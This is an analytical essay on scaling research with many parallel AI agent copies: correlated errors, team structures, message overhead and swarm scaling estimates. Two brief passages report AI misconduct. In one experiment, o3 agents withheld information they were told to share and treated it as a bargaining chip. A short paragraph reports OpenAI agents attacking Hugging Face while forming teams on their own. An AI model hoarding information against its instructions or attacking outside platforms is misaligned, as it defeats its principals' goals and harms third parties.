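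If the GSM-Hard values for first answers still held at these sizes, 10,000 copies would be worth about 23 independent ones, and 20,000 would be worth about 27. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested at most 30 copies and recommend a new pilot for larger groups.

### Repeated ideas and shared errors

Copies can also waste effort by proposing the same ideas, before there is any answer to check. Suppose a model has M equally likely ideas about a problem and each of N copies proposes one. The expected number of distinct ideas is M(1 − (1 − 1/M)^N). With 2,000 possible ideas, 10,000 copies find about 1,987 of them, and another 10,000 copies add only about 13. Real models favour some ideas over others, so they repeat themselves sooner.

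In 2024, Si and colleagues had language-technology experts and an AI agent write research ideas for blind review. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), the agent produced duplicate ideas and was poor at evaluating its own work. When Si and colleagues later had people carry out both sets of ideas, those that had seemed highly novel did not hold up. The survey also notes that a pool of ideas can become narrower even when each idea in it scores well for novelty.

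Starting each copy afresh does not prevent this. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how lists of fitness products from a hundred fresh sessions converge on the same needs and product forms. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that asking for one product idea in each of many independent sessions sharply reduced diversity, plausibly because a model writing a long list can avoid repeating its earlier ideas, whereas separate copies all start with the idea they are most likely to produce. A laboratory that starts 10,000 copies with the same prompt may therefore get many similar ideas.

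AI agents' research ideas may narrow when they choose an approach. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared the ideas of populations of AI agents with papers that human researchers wrote in 2026. The agents matched the papers' problems and motivations many times more often than the papers' approaches and research plans. This suggests that some approaches people find worth pursuing have a very small p for these models, though it doesn't prove that the agents' approaches were worse.

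Errors are correlated even between models from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula for the effective number, the three models were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people whose errors had a correlation of 0.2 would be worth about 2.1.

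When models share errors, a vote among them can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of them. When several models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

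### Making the copies less alike

Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue that AI groups can have the benefits of diversity with much less difficulty than human groups. People who think very differently often find it hard to communicate and work together, while differences in training or architecture cause no personal friction between models. If this is right, a laboratory could sustain a wider range of approaches than most human organisations can. Singer and Garzino Demo rely on the history of science and on mathematical models of problem-solving, and report no experiments with AI agents. They suggest varying the sampling randomness, the prompts and the models themselves.

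Raising a model's sampling *temperature* makes it choose less likely words more often. Bay and Yearick cite a competition report in which high-temperature sampling removed most of the correlation between one model's errors. The accuracy of votes can still stop improving if the most common answer stays the same. They have proposed testing whether more varied sampling makes votes more accurate, but have not run the test.

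The laboratory can prompt each copy differently, for example by telling one to reason like a statistician and another like a chip designer. This costs almost nothing, but in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, repeatedly telling a model to make its ideas bolder greatly reduced their diversity. Singer and Garzino Demo also accept that a model prompted to criticise its own work will usually still have the gaps in knowledge that caused the mistake.

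*Fine-tuned variants.* Training copies further on different material, such as biology papers for some and legal texts for others, should change them more deeply than a prompt does. There is little evidence on this, however, and related models can remain very similar. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two Llama models, one of which builds on the other, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Variants also reduce the advantage of a shared base model, because the laboratory has to fine-tune each of them again when the base model improves.

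Mixing different models has the best experimental support, but the gains are modest and may shrink as models improve, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also found that more accurate models make more similar errors. A mixed group can also gain diversity by including weaker models. Bertalanič and Fortuna's mixed group of 30 scored 44.5% on MMLU-Hard, versus 57.9% for Qwen alone, although the mixed group answered a smaller set of questions.

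Bertalanič and Fortuna's formula for groups within a population shows how much variants could help the laboratory. Suppose the correlation ρ is 0.5 between copies of the same variant and 0.1 between copies of different variants. With one variant, 10,000 copies are worth two independent ones. If the laboratory divides them equally among ten variants, they are worth about seven. Adding more variants cannot raise this above ten, because the correlation of 0.1 between variants remains.

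### Measuring p and ρ in a pilot

A laboratory can estimate both quantities before it pays for thousands of copies:

1. It collects at least 200 tasks that resemble its real work and whose answers it already knows, such as past experiments that the model has not seen in training.
2. It runs many separate copies on each task, with the prompts and sampling settings that it plans to use. The share of correct attempts estimates p for that task.
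3. It calculates coverage for groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, and plots the unsolved share on logarithmic scales. A straight line indicates a power law, and its slope gives −α.
4. For right-or-wrong answers, it takes the share of correct attempts s and the share of pairs in which both copies are right, b. Then ρ = (b − s²)/(s(1 − s)). For numerical estimates, it measures the correlation between two copies' errors across the tasks.

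For example, if copies are right 60% of the time and both members of a pair are right 50% of the time, ρ = (0.50 − 0.36)/0.24 ≈ 0.58, so the effective number of copies cannot exceed about 1.7. This ρ is high whenever copies succeed and fail on the same tasks, including when some tasks are harder than others. It is therefore wrong to use it for coverage, which depends on the spread of p.

The pilot is least informative about the hardest tasks. If 1,000 attempts all fail, p could still be as high as about 0.3% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, at least one of 10,000 copies would almost certainly succeed, whereas at p = 0 they would all fail. We could tell these cases apart only by running more attempts or by finding partial progress that someone can recognise.

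Suppose that in the illustrative laboratory's pilot, 60% of tasks remain unsolved after 10 attempts and 40% after 100. This gives α ≈ 0.18. If the power law continues, 10,000 copies leave about 18% unsolved and 20,000 leave about 16%. Doubling the copies raises the number of solved tasks by only about 2.5%, provided every copy attempts every task and the check is reliable. The projection assumes 100 times as many attempts per task as the pilot made, so the laboratory should run all 10,000 copies on a few of the tasks before buying more.

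## Choosing how copies divide and combine their work

When many separate copies have failed at a problem, more attempts by the same model usually add little. The laboratory can instead split the problem among copies and combine their findings. Together, the copies can take on work that would not fit into one copy's context, but they have to use tokens to share information.

### Four ways to arrange a team

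*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single *agent* (a copy that uses tools in a loop, choosing each step after seeing the result of the last) with four kinds of team. To see how they differ, suppose a training run became unstable after a week and the laboratory wants to know why. The cause could lie in the data, the code, the settings or the chips.

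- *No contact.* Every copy gets the whole question and writes its own report. Nobody splits the work, and the copies pass nothing to one another. A person or a further copy then has to check the reports and merge them.
- *Coordinator and workers.* One copy splits the question and sends one worker to the data, another to the code and a third to the hardware logs. The workers report only to the coordinator, which checks their findings, asks for more work and writes the conclusion.
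- *Equals.* The copies divide the question among themselves or all start on it at once. Over several rounds, each sends its findings to all the others and challenges their explanations, and the team settles on an answer by agreement or by vote.
- *Mixture.* A coordinator assigns the parts and writes the conclusion, but the workers can also message one another. The copy that finds a corrupted batch of data can ask the hardware worker directly whether a chip failed at the same minute.

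A single copy keeps all its findings in one context, so it can notice, for example, that a corrupted batch went through a failing chip. In a team, one copy may know about the batch and another about the chip, and they will miss the connection unless a message includes the right detail.

### What the messages cost

In a team of equals, each of N copies can exchange messages with N − 1 others. Multiplying these numbers counts every pair twice, so the team has N(N − 1)/2 links. A coordinator with N workers needs only N links.

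| Copies or workers | Links among equals | Links to a coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 45 | 10 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 10,000 |

Wu, Liang and Hu point out in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) that the quadratic formula gives the number of links agents could use, which may be far more than they do use. Reading is the larger burden. If each of the illustrative laboratory's 10,000 copies sent a 500-token report to all the others, every copy would have to read 5 million tokens. Together they would have to read 50 billion tokens, more than the 43 billion they can write in a day.

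A coordinator saves the workers this reading but must read 5 million tokens itself. The laboratory can avoid that by adding layers of coordinators. If each coordinator handles ten copies, 10,000 workers need 1,000 coordinators, and these need 100, then 10, then one. That adds 1,111 copies, a modest increase of about 11%. However, a finding passes through four summaries on its way to the top, and any of them can leave out an important detail.

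### What small teams gain and lose

Kim and colleagues tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All arrangements had the same tools and task prompts. Most teams consisted of three agents, plus a coordinator where the arrangement required one. The April 2026 version of the study covers six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Task | One agent's success rate | Change with no contact | Change with a coordinator |
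|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Questions for a junior analyst | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across many websites | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Workbench | Office tasks such as email and scheduling | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported software faults | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |

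The changes are relative, so +81% means a rise from 35% to 63%. Teams of equals did best on BrowseComp-Plus (+9%) and Workbench (+6%), and mixtures lost least on PlanCraft (−39%). The average change across all benchmarks and team types was −0.3%.

The agents' logs show why the results differ so much. In PlanCraft, a single agent looks up a recipe, moves the ingredients and crafts the item. A coordinator assigned one agent to research the recipe, one to check the inventory and one to do the crafting, but only the crafting job was necessary. The financial questions did have separate parts, so one agent could read the news, another could read the company's official filings and a third could examine the effects on its operations.

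The no-contact results would look better if the agents' answers had been merged sensibly. To measure parallel work by itself, Kim and colleagues had a program join the answers without comparing them or taking a vote, but a laboratory that can recognise a correct answer would keep that one.

The comparison of token use is also unclear. The study describes the reasoning budgets as equal, at about 4,800 tokens per attempt. But teams with a coordinator succeeded about as often on average as single agents (46% versus 47%) and had less than a third as many successes per token. The teams must have used about three times as many tokens, perhaps because the equal budgets did not cover messages.

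If that ratio held on Finance Agent, the laboratory could have run three separate attempts at each question on the same budget as one coordinated attempt. With a perfect check to pick out any correct answer, the three attempts would have solved up to 72% of the questions, compared with the team's 63%. The real figure would be lower, because some questions are hard for every copy. Few financial questions come with a perfect check, which is a better argument for the coordinator than the 81% gain.

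### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues report that errors grow 17.2-fold in teams without contact, 7.8-fold in teams of equals, 5.1-fold in mixed teams and 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of the extra work that coordination failures cause, so they don't show that separate agents make 17 times as many mistakes. It is also unclear what such an estimate means for agents that never communicate. Measured by failed tasks, the increase was only about 1.1- to 1.3-fold. In the study's statistical model, the log-based figure had no significant effect on success once the other measures of coordination were included.

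Single agents failed to use something they had already established in 16% to 25% of cases, compared with 8% for teams with a coordinator. Mixtures misread messages, made conflicting assignments or had similar failures in 12% of cases, compared with 2% for teams with a coordinator.

### When one copy is already good

Kim and colleagues are most confident in their finding that coordination adds less once a single agent does well. They put the threshold at a success rate of about 45%. Part of the effect is arithmetic, since an agent that already succeeds 90% of the time can improve by at most 11% in relative terms. The overhead of exchanging messages stays the same however small the possible gain, so it can turn a small benefit into a loss.

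The 45% rule fitted 15 of the 16 model-benchmark combinations on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. However, average results on two benchmarks did not fit it. Terminal-Bench was below the threshold, but using a coordinator still made results worse. Workbench was well above it, but agents working as equals did slightly better than one agent.

The statistical support is weaker than the study suggests. The term that measures whether extra agents help less when a single agent is good has a p-value of 0.004 if every result is treated as independent. The p-value rises to 0.105, which is not significant, when the analysis accounts for similarity between results on the same benchmark. A related term remains significant, but it shows only that success is higher on tasks that single agents do well. With only six benchmarks, the 45% figure is a rough guide.

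Kim and colleagues also built an equation to predict success from the model, the task and the arrangement. It explains about 37% of the variation in results and picks the best arrangement in 87% of the cases they held back, all from the same six benchmarks. They then tried it on three newer models, again on BrowseComp-Plus:

| Model | One agent | Best team | Mixture, predicted | Mixture, actual |
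|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 48% | 56% | 40% |

The equation predicted that the mixture would do best for all three models, but a coordinator or a team of equals did best each time. The general findings were more reliable. They held in 11 of 15 checks, and the model with the best single agent again gained least from a team. All three models have the same score on the general intelligence index that the equation uses, yet their single-agent results differ by up to 11 percentage points, so a laboratory has to measure its own model on its own tasks.

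### When a larger team does worse

Experiments that vary team size often find a best size, after which results decline. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) had one to eight agents discuss exam questions over three rounds. The agents spoke in turn, each after reading everything said so far, and the first agent gave the final answer. With capable models, accuracy often rose and then fell as the number of agents increased. Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from 2024, scored 61% on abstract algebra with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. These scores come from a test that padded every conversation to the same length, so longer contexts cannot explain the decline.

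Each of these scores comes from 17 questions answered three times. The fall from 73% to 65% is only four answers out of 51, which could easily be chance. Other declines were much larger, but in some cases the score had not risen first. On formal logic, Llama-3.1-70B scored 59% alone and 25% with eight agents, and the small models that Li and colleagues tested got steadily worse as agents were added. A freer debate format raised Llama-3.1-70B's best algebra score to 75%, reached with four or five agents, but the score fell to 50% with six.

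One of their transcripts shows how agents can abandon a correct line of reasoning during a discussion. Three agents had to find which of the numbers 0 to 4 make x⁵ + 3x³ + x² + 2x divisible by 5. They tested 0 and 1 correctly. For 2, one agent evaluated a different polynomial, and the others accepted the result. None of them tested 3 or 4. By the last round they were discussing the wrong polynomial, and they answered "0", although 4 is also a solution. A single copy could have made the same mistake, but there would have been no other agents to confirm it.

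Larger teams can also divide into camps. Shaw's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* describes an experiment from a joint laboratory of NTT Research and Harvard, in which each agent sees a small part of a hidden flag and the group has to name the country. Accuracy was highest with 16 agents and lower with 4, 64 or 128. The larger groups had more information, because each extra agent brought another view of the flag, but they also had more agents whose part fitted the wrong country, and these agents reinforced one another. In one run, 16 agents agreed on the right flag while 64 split between two answers. The article is NTT Research's own summary of a paper still under review, and Shaw notes that the best group size depends on the task, the model and how the agents communicate.

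In that experiment, the best result came from using GPT-5.4 as the manager to combine reports from GPT-4o observers. GPT-4o did much worse in the same role. Kim and colleagues found the opposite on web browsing, where a stronger model helped more as a worker than as the coordinator. Both results make sense if the stronger model should do the difficult reasoning. In the flag experiment, the manager does it, because looking at part of a flag is easy and weighing the reports is hard. In web research, the workers have to find the facts.

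Some agents also keep useful information to themselves. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, gave each agent tasks that needed four pieces of information, most of them held by others. Sharing cost nothing, and the instructions told every agent to maximise the group's revenue. Perfect cooperation would complete 204 tasks with 10 agents and 400 with 20. The models completed fewer:

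| Model | Tasks, 10 agents | Tasks, 20 agents | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 293 | 79%, then 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 204 | 65%, then 51% |
| o3-mini | 103 | 187 | 50%, then 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84 | 82 | 41%, then 20% |
| o3 | 34 | 73 | 17%, then 18% |

Treating each increase as 2^λ gives a λ of about 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 0.63 for Claude Sonnet 4. DeepSeek-R1 did not improve with ten more agents, although its results varied widely between runs. These values are probably too high for research on a single problem, because here each new agent came with two tasks of its own.

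OpenAI's o3 did badly at both sizes, and Yadav and colleagues found out why by automating one side of the exchange at a time. When the system automatically sent requested information, teams of o3 agents reached 95% of the maximum. When the system made the requests and the agents decided whether to answer, they reached 15%. In their private notes, the agents often treated information as something to trade, and one called a figure "a great bargaining chip".

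Larger teams also use more tokens. Wu and colleagues took their title from *The Mythical Man-Month*, Fred Brooks's 1975 book, which argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. They had 1 to 32 agents build web applications such as an online shop and a library system. Tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents in most of the projects, but total tokens rose with every increase in team size.

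That minimum says little about the best team for getting the work done. Suppose that a project costs F tokens whatever the size of the team, plus c for each agent and d for each pair. The tokens per agent are then:

F/N + c + d(N − 1)/2

The fixed overhead dominates in small teams and the overhead from pairs of agents dominates in large ones, so there is a minimum in between even if the extra agents contribute nothing. To show that eight agents are better than one, Wu and colleagues would have to compare the applications' quality or completion time at each team size.

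### Training models to work together

The teams in these experiments relied on prompts to coordinate. The experimenters wrote the instructions and decided who could message whom, and they mostly used models from 2024 and 2025. In *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), Epoch AI argued that such arrangements would not last. Users once had to tell models to think step by step, but better training made that unnecessary, and Epoch AI expected the same to happen with teamwork instructions.

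Epoch AI's main example was Claude Research, Anthropic's system for answering complicated questions. Its prompts specified separate roles for searching and for citations, and how many agents to start. The team of agents beat a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90% on Anthropic's internal test, but used 3.75 times as many tokens. Epoch AI expected future models to decide for themselves how many copies to start, how to split a task and what to do when two copies interfere with each other.

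Reinforcement learning can teach copies to divide and combine their work roughly the same way it teaches reasoning. Several copies attempt a task together and can exchange messages. If they all receive a reward when the team succeeds, training strengthens useful messages along with good individual work. A shared reward also strengthens some useless behaviour, because a copy that did nothing gets the same reward as the one that found the answer.

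According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the company sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to achieve objectives together. Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and incoming messages disrupted their work. Brown said that training models to work together was very difficult. He attributed the success mainly to the models becoming more general and powerful, and gave few details of what else had changed.

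When hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, they formed teams and divided the work without being told to. This is good evidence that prompts no longer have to assign roles, though it doesn't show whether the teams achieved more than the same agents would have separately.

Understanding AI has reported two recent results on teams of agents. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 with 1, 10, 30 and 100 agents, and most of the improvement came between 1 and 10. With a two-hour limit, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time. Researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, found that teams beat single agents on some benchmarks even when the single agents had plenty of time. On one task, only the team finished. Teams helped most on long tasks where the agents could check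 their progress along the way.

Neither result includes a comparison of the same base model with and without cooperative training, so the gains may come from stronger models or more computing. Brown himself credited the multi-agent approach with less than 10% of the Navier–Stokes result and the underlying model with most of it.

The best reason to expect cooperative training to help comes from the experiment on withheld information. Yadav and colleagues nearly doubled GPT-5-mini's output by instructing it to ask for what it needed, send what others asked for, and submit finished work at once. A small bonus for sharing nearly tripled o3's output. These models could already do the tasks but lacked the habit of helping, which training can plausibly change. Training might also produce shorter messages and better divisions of labour, but it will not make ten workers useful on a three-step task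 that needs only one.

### Deciding between one copy, separate copies and a team

For a particular kind of task, a laboratory can choose an arrangement as follows:

1. Give a sample of real tasks to single copies, with as many tokens as a team would use. If one copy usually succeeds, assign one copy to each task.
2. If single copies often fail, find out whether the task has parts that need little from one another. If every step depends on the last, stay with one copy, or use separate copies where a reliable check can pick out a correct answer.
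3. If the task does have separate parts, try a coordinator with three or four workers. Allow direct messages where one worker's discovery should change what another does next, as in a search across many websites.
4. Compare the team with separate copies at the same token cost and also at the same deadline. A team that is faster but no better may still be worth its cost if other work is waiting for the result.
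5. Double the team and compare again. Stop when the added copies would achieve more on a different task.

A team is probably too large if its token use rises faster than its results, or if a smaller team gets the same answer in slightly more time. Earlier signs appear in the messages: workers repeat one another's searches, the final report omits things they found, or two rival answers each keep the support of at least a quarter of the team after several rounds. This last sign was the definition of polarisation in the flag experiment. Repetition is a weaker sign than it seems, because Kim and colleagues found only a slight negative correlation (−0.14) between success and high overlap in the agents' work.

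For the illustrative laboratory, these results favour many small teams over one large one. It could form 1,000 teams, each with a coordinator and nine workers, which would need 9,000 links instead of 50 million. With another 10,000 copies, it could form 1,000 more teams of the same size. Research output would then roughly double, provided the laboratory had another 1,000 equally valuable questions and could run the experiments to answer them. If all the copies have to work on one question, the experiments with small teams offer much less guidance, since the largest experiment used 128 agents.

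## Estimating what thousands of copies add together

Some goals don't divide into a thousand separate questions. If the laboratory wants one proof, or one training method that beats all the others, its 10,000 copies have to work on the same problem as a swarm. To estimate what they will produce, we have to start from how results grow in smaller swarms and then judge how long that growth can last.

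### Comparing a swarm with one copy that thinks longer

In *Swarm Scaling* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord, of Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, treats swarms as a new form of *inference scaling*, which means getting better results by using more compute while a trained model runs. The older form gives one copy more tokens to think with. Comparing the two gives a way to fit λ to a swarm's results:

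1. Run a single copy with several token budgets and record its score at each.
2. Run swarms of N copies in which each copy uses t tokens.
3. For each swarm, find the budget T at which a single copy gets the same score.
4. Calculate λ = ln(T/t) / ln N. With several swarm sizes, λ is the slope of ln(T/t) against ln N.

Suppose, as an illustration, that every copy in a swarm uses 1 million tokens and the scores are these:

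| Score | Tokens one copy needs | Copies a swarm needs |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 million | 1 |
| 46% | 2 million | 4 |
| 52% | 4 million | 16 |
| 58% | 8 million | 64 |

Four copies match one copy with twice the tokens, so λ = ln 2 / ln 4 = 0.5. The larger swarms give the same value.

Ord found roughly this pattern in practice. *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, describes his finding that a swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent for the same performance. Each of the four therefore used half as many tokens as the single agent, and since they ran in parallel, they could in theory finish in half the time. Ord also reports that ten times as many agents achieve as much as one agent using three to five times as many tokens. Understanding AI reports that he estimates λ at 0.5 to 0.7 for swarms of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

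Each figure roughly implies the other. If four agents do as much work as one agent given twice the tokens, then 4^λ = 2 and λ = 0.5. Ten agents should then do as much as one agent given 10^0.5 ≈ 3.2 times the tokens, which is the low end of Ord's range. The high end is 10^0.7 ≈ 5.0. In general, to do the same work as a single copy, N copies need N^(1−λ) times the total tokens and N^(−λ) times the time. With λ = 0.7, four agents would need only about 1.5 times the tokens and 38% of the time.

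Small errors in the scores can change the estimate of λ a lot. In the illustrative table, if the four-copy swarm's true score were 44% instead of 46%, λ would be 0.33, and if it were 48%, λ would be 0.67. Estimating λ reliably to two digits requires many tasks and a wide range of swarm sizes.

The method also fails when no single copy reaches the swarm's score. On one task in the experiments by Microsoft and Berkeley, only the team finished. The formula then has no value for T, so the team's advantage on that task can't be expressed in tokens.

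### What Ord's λ leaves out

Ord takes his λ from the economists' "stepping on toes" parameter, but it differs from the λ in the progress equation. Ord's λ determines how many tokens one copy would need to match a swarm on a given task, while the λ in the progress equation determines how much faster the whole technology improves when more researchers work on it. The two are equal only if a copy that processes ten times the tokens in a year also makes ten times the progress.

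That is a strong assumption, because extra thinking on one question usually has diminishing returns and doesn't speed up an experiment that is already running. Suppose a copy with ten times the tokens produces only twice as many useful results, so its output rises as the 0.3 power of its tokens. Ten copies, which are equivalent to one copy with 3.2 to 5 times the tokens, would then produce 1.4 to 1.6 times the results of one copy. The corresponding λ for research output is only about 0.15 to 0.21.

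There is also an error in the other direction, because Ord's figure describes agents that share a task, and a laboratory with many good questions can divide its copies among them. Copies on separate questions interfere with each other much less, so the λ for all of the laboratory's work could be higher than the λ for one swarm. I expect the spread of questions to matter more than the conversion in the last paragraph for a laboratory's ordinary work, and less for a single hard problem.

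### Simulating research as a network of steps

A constant λ also doesn't explain why extra copies help less. One reason is that research steps depend on each other, which Wenhao Chai simulates in *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (2026). Chai represents a task as a network of steps, each of which can start only when the steps it builds on are complete. In a search for a good way to train a model, for example, the first step is the existing recipe. The next steps each change one thing about it, and later steps change those variants again or merge several of them.

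In what Chai calls a standard swarm, a coordinator starts a new agent on an available step whenever another agent runs out of steps. Chai scores each run by the share of all steps the swarm finishes and by the value of the best step it has found so far. The first score suits a job like mapping out every option, while the second suits a search where only the best recipe matters.

The networks have about 723 steps in 17 layers. Most steps are in the upper half, and a step in the deepest layer takes ten times as long as the first step. Improvements also become rarer with depth. Near the start, about five in six variants improve on the recipe they modify, but only about one in three do in the deepest layer.

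Chai fitted the pattern of connections to two real searches, one for a way to train a language model and the other for a way to train an image generator. In the simulated networks, the best recipe is 94% of the way down for the language model and 88% for the image generator, compared with 94% and 92% in the real searches.

These values limit the useful size of a swarm. If we ignore random variation, one agent needs roughly 3,000 units of time to finish every step, where the first step takes one unit. The longest chain passes through all 17 layers and takes 93.5 units, however many agents there are. A swarm can therefore finish at most about 33 times as fast as a single agent. The widest layer has roughly 90 steps, so about 90 agents can reach this limit, and more would not help even without message overhead. If the laboratory put all 10,000 copies on one such task, about 9,900 of them would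 be idle.

A swarm's advantage in reaching the best score depends on how well a single agent chooses which variants to try. An agent with excellent research taste would skip most of the variants that the winning recipe doesn't build on. One with poor taste would have to try nearly everything, so extra copies would save it much more time. To that extent, a better base model makes extra copies less valuable on this kind of search.

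The laboratory could also use its spare copies to restart the search in other directions. Chai gives each network its own level of promise, and about one in six contains a recipe that scores at least 0.95 on a scale where 1 is an excellent result. Twelve independent searches would have an 89% chance of including at least one such network. At 90 agents per search, 10,000 copies could run about 110 searches at once. That is far more than could improve the simulated result, because the simulation counts any score above 1 as 1. Copies of one model may not start in independent directions, which would make the real benefit smaller.

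I don't much trust the exact limit of 33. The records of the real searches include only the steps that someone tried, and a larger swarm might have opened branches that aren't in the network at all. The limit also assumes that deeper steps take longer. If all steps took equally long, the limit would be 723/17, or about 43. But it seems hard to avoid the general prediction that a swarm's results grow almost in proportion to its size while plenty of steps are available, and then stop growing. A λ from four agents describes the early, nearly proportional growth.

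### Three runs with hundreds or thousands of agents

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the prize problem asks whether smooth flows in three dimensions always stay smooth. OpenAI's 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, which is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a hundred years of one agent's time.

Understanding AI reports that Noam Brown had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents. He thought 1,000 might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not repeated the run with fewer agents because such runs are so expensive. If Ord's range held at this scale, 1,000 agents would have taken 12 to 18 days instead of under four, using a third to a half as many agent-hours. One agent would have taken one to six years.

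The result comes from OpenAI's own announcement in September 2026. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, requires publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, so it cannot recognise a solution before the second half of 2028. VentureBeat reported in its headline about the run that OpenAI couldn't rule out having benefited from a researcher's private data in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. If it did, some of the credit belongs to that data rather than to the number of agents or the model.

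In the GPT-Rosalind study, thousands of agents analysed gene changes in 32 minutes, and experts preferred the results 75% of the time. This is good evidence that a large group of agents can finish useful scientific work quickly, but it doesn't give a value for λ. A preference rate measures how often one answer looked better than another, not how much more research went into it. A 75% rate could come from a large improvement or from a small one that experts consistently noticed. Experts can also prefer an explanation that later turns out to be wrong, so the strongest check would be to test the predictions in a laboratory.

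Analysing gene changes may also be easy to divide among agents. If each agent can take a different change without needing the others' results, λ is close to 1, regardless of its value for a proof.

alphaXiv, a website where researchers discuss papers, had 936 agents do open-ended research over 12 weeks. The work was rigorous but seldom novel. If all the agents had been active the whole time, they would have used nearly 1.9 million agent-hours, more than twice the total for Navier–Stokes.

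The agents used several different models, so we can't tell from them how copies of one base model would have done. Still, a mixture of models should, if anything, produce more varied ideas than copies of a single one, which makes the lack of novelty more discouraging. The lack of novelty also fits the earlier evidence that models find problems worth studying more easily than new approaches to them.

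The goals may explain the difference between these results as much as the swarms do. The Navier–Stokes agents had a famous question to answer and a standard of proof to meet. The alphaXiv agents could produce sound work without finding anything important, and rewarding 936 agents for importance is much harder than rewarding them for correctness.

### Naam's case that the gains flatten

Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that forecasts of runaway AI progress far overestimate what added copies contribute. He grants that swarms add *speed*, the ability to solve the same problems sooner, but argues that they add little *intelligence*, the ability to solve harder ones.

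He ranks possible returns from output that grows faster than the number of agents down to output that barely grows. *Logarithmic* returns, where every tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount of output, rank below the power laws. Returns where each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, perhaps up to a fixed ceiling, rank lower still.

In one of his charts, the unit is the gain from the first tenfold increase, from one agent to ten. The same unit makes it easy to see how fast the possibilities diverge:

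| Type of return | Total gain, 100 agents | 10,000 agents | 1 billion agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1.40 (Chan and colleagues) | 26 | 16,500 | 165 billion |
| λ = 1 | 11 | 1,111 | 111 million |
| λ = 0.7 | 6 | 157 | 497,000 |
| λ = 0.5 | 4.2 | 46 | 14,600 |
| Logarithmic | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Each tenfold increase adds half as much as the last | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2 |

All the rows are the same at ten agents by construction. The gain from 10 to 100 agents is a useful test because it should be three to five times the gain from 1 to 10 if Ord's λ applies directly to output, and no larger than that gain if Naam is right.

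Naam says the clearest evidence from larger teams points to returns that are logarithmic or weaker. Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5.5 fit this, and also his distinction between speed and intelligence, since the smaller teams caught up once they had more time.

He concludes from this that even billions of copies of today's models are unlikely to make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems, unless someone finds much better ways for agents to divide such problems. He expects self-improving AI to need such conceptual breakthroughs before it can sustain itself. He accepts that parallel agents can automate a search through many possible settings, and says he will revise his view as new data arrives.

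Logarithmic returns would be a serious obstacle to a feedback loop. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency needs 20% more research than the last one and lets the laboratory run twice as many copies. With λ = 0.5, the extra copies raise output by 41%, so the next doubling comes sooner. With logarithmic returns, where one copy produces 1 unit of output and each tenfold increase in copies adds 1 more unit, going from 10,000 to 20,000 copies raises output from 5 units to 5.3, or only 6%, so the next doubling takes longer.

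### How far Naam and Ord disagree

Ord and Naam can both be right about the same experiment. In the illustrative table of scores, λ is 0.5 at every size, and each fourfold increase in copies adds the same 6 percentage points. As the number of copies grows, the swarm's equivalent tokens follow a power law and its score rises logarithmically. This happens whenever a single copy's score rises with the logarithm of its tokens, and Naam notes that many such curves look roughly logarithmic over the range people have measured. Ten times the copies then add 50% to 70% as many points as ten times the tokens.

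So at least part of the dispute is about which unit to use for research output. The last 5,000 copies add very little if output behaves like points on a test, but a substantial fraction if it behaves like effort. Benchmark scores don't settle this, because a score cannot exceed 100%, while the results of a research programme have no maximum. The points near the top of a benchmark may also come from problems far harder and more valuable than the rest.

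Clark quotes Ord as saying he had hoped that λ would be lower for AI agents, because that would have made an intelligence explosion less likely. Ord finds, however, that it is close to economists' estimates for human teams. A λ of 0.5 to 0.7 means that copies become steadily less efficient as their number grows. But a laboratory that can multiply its copies much faster than any employer can hire people might still gain a lot of speed.

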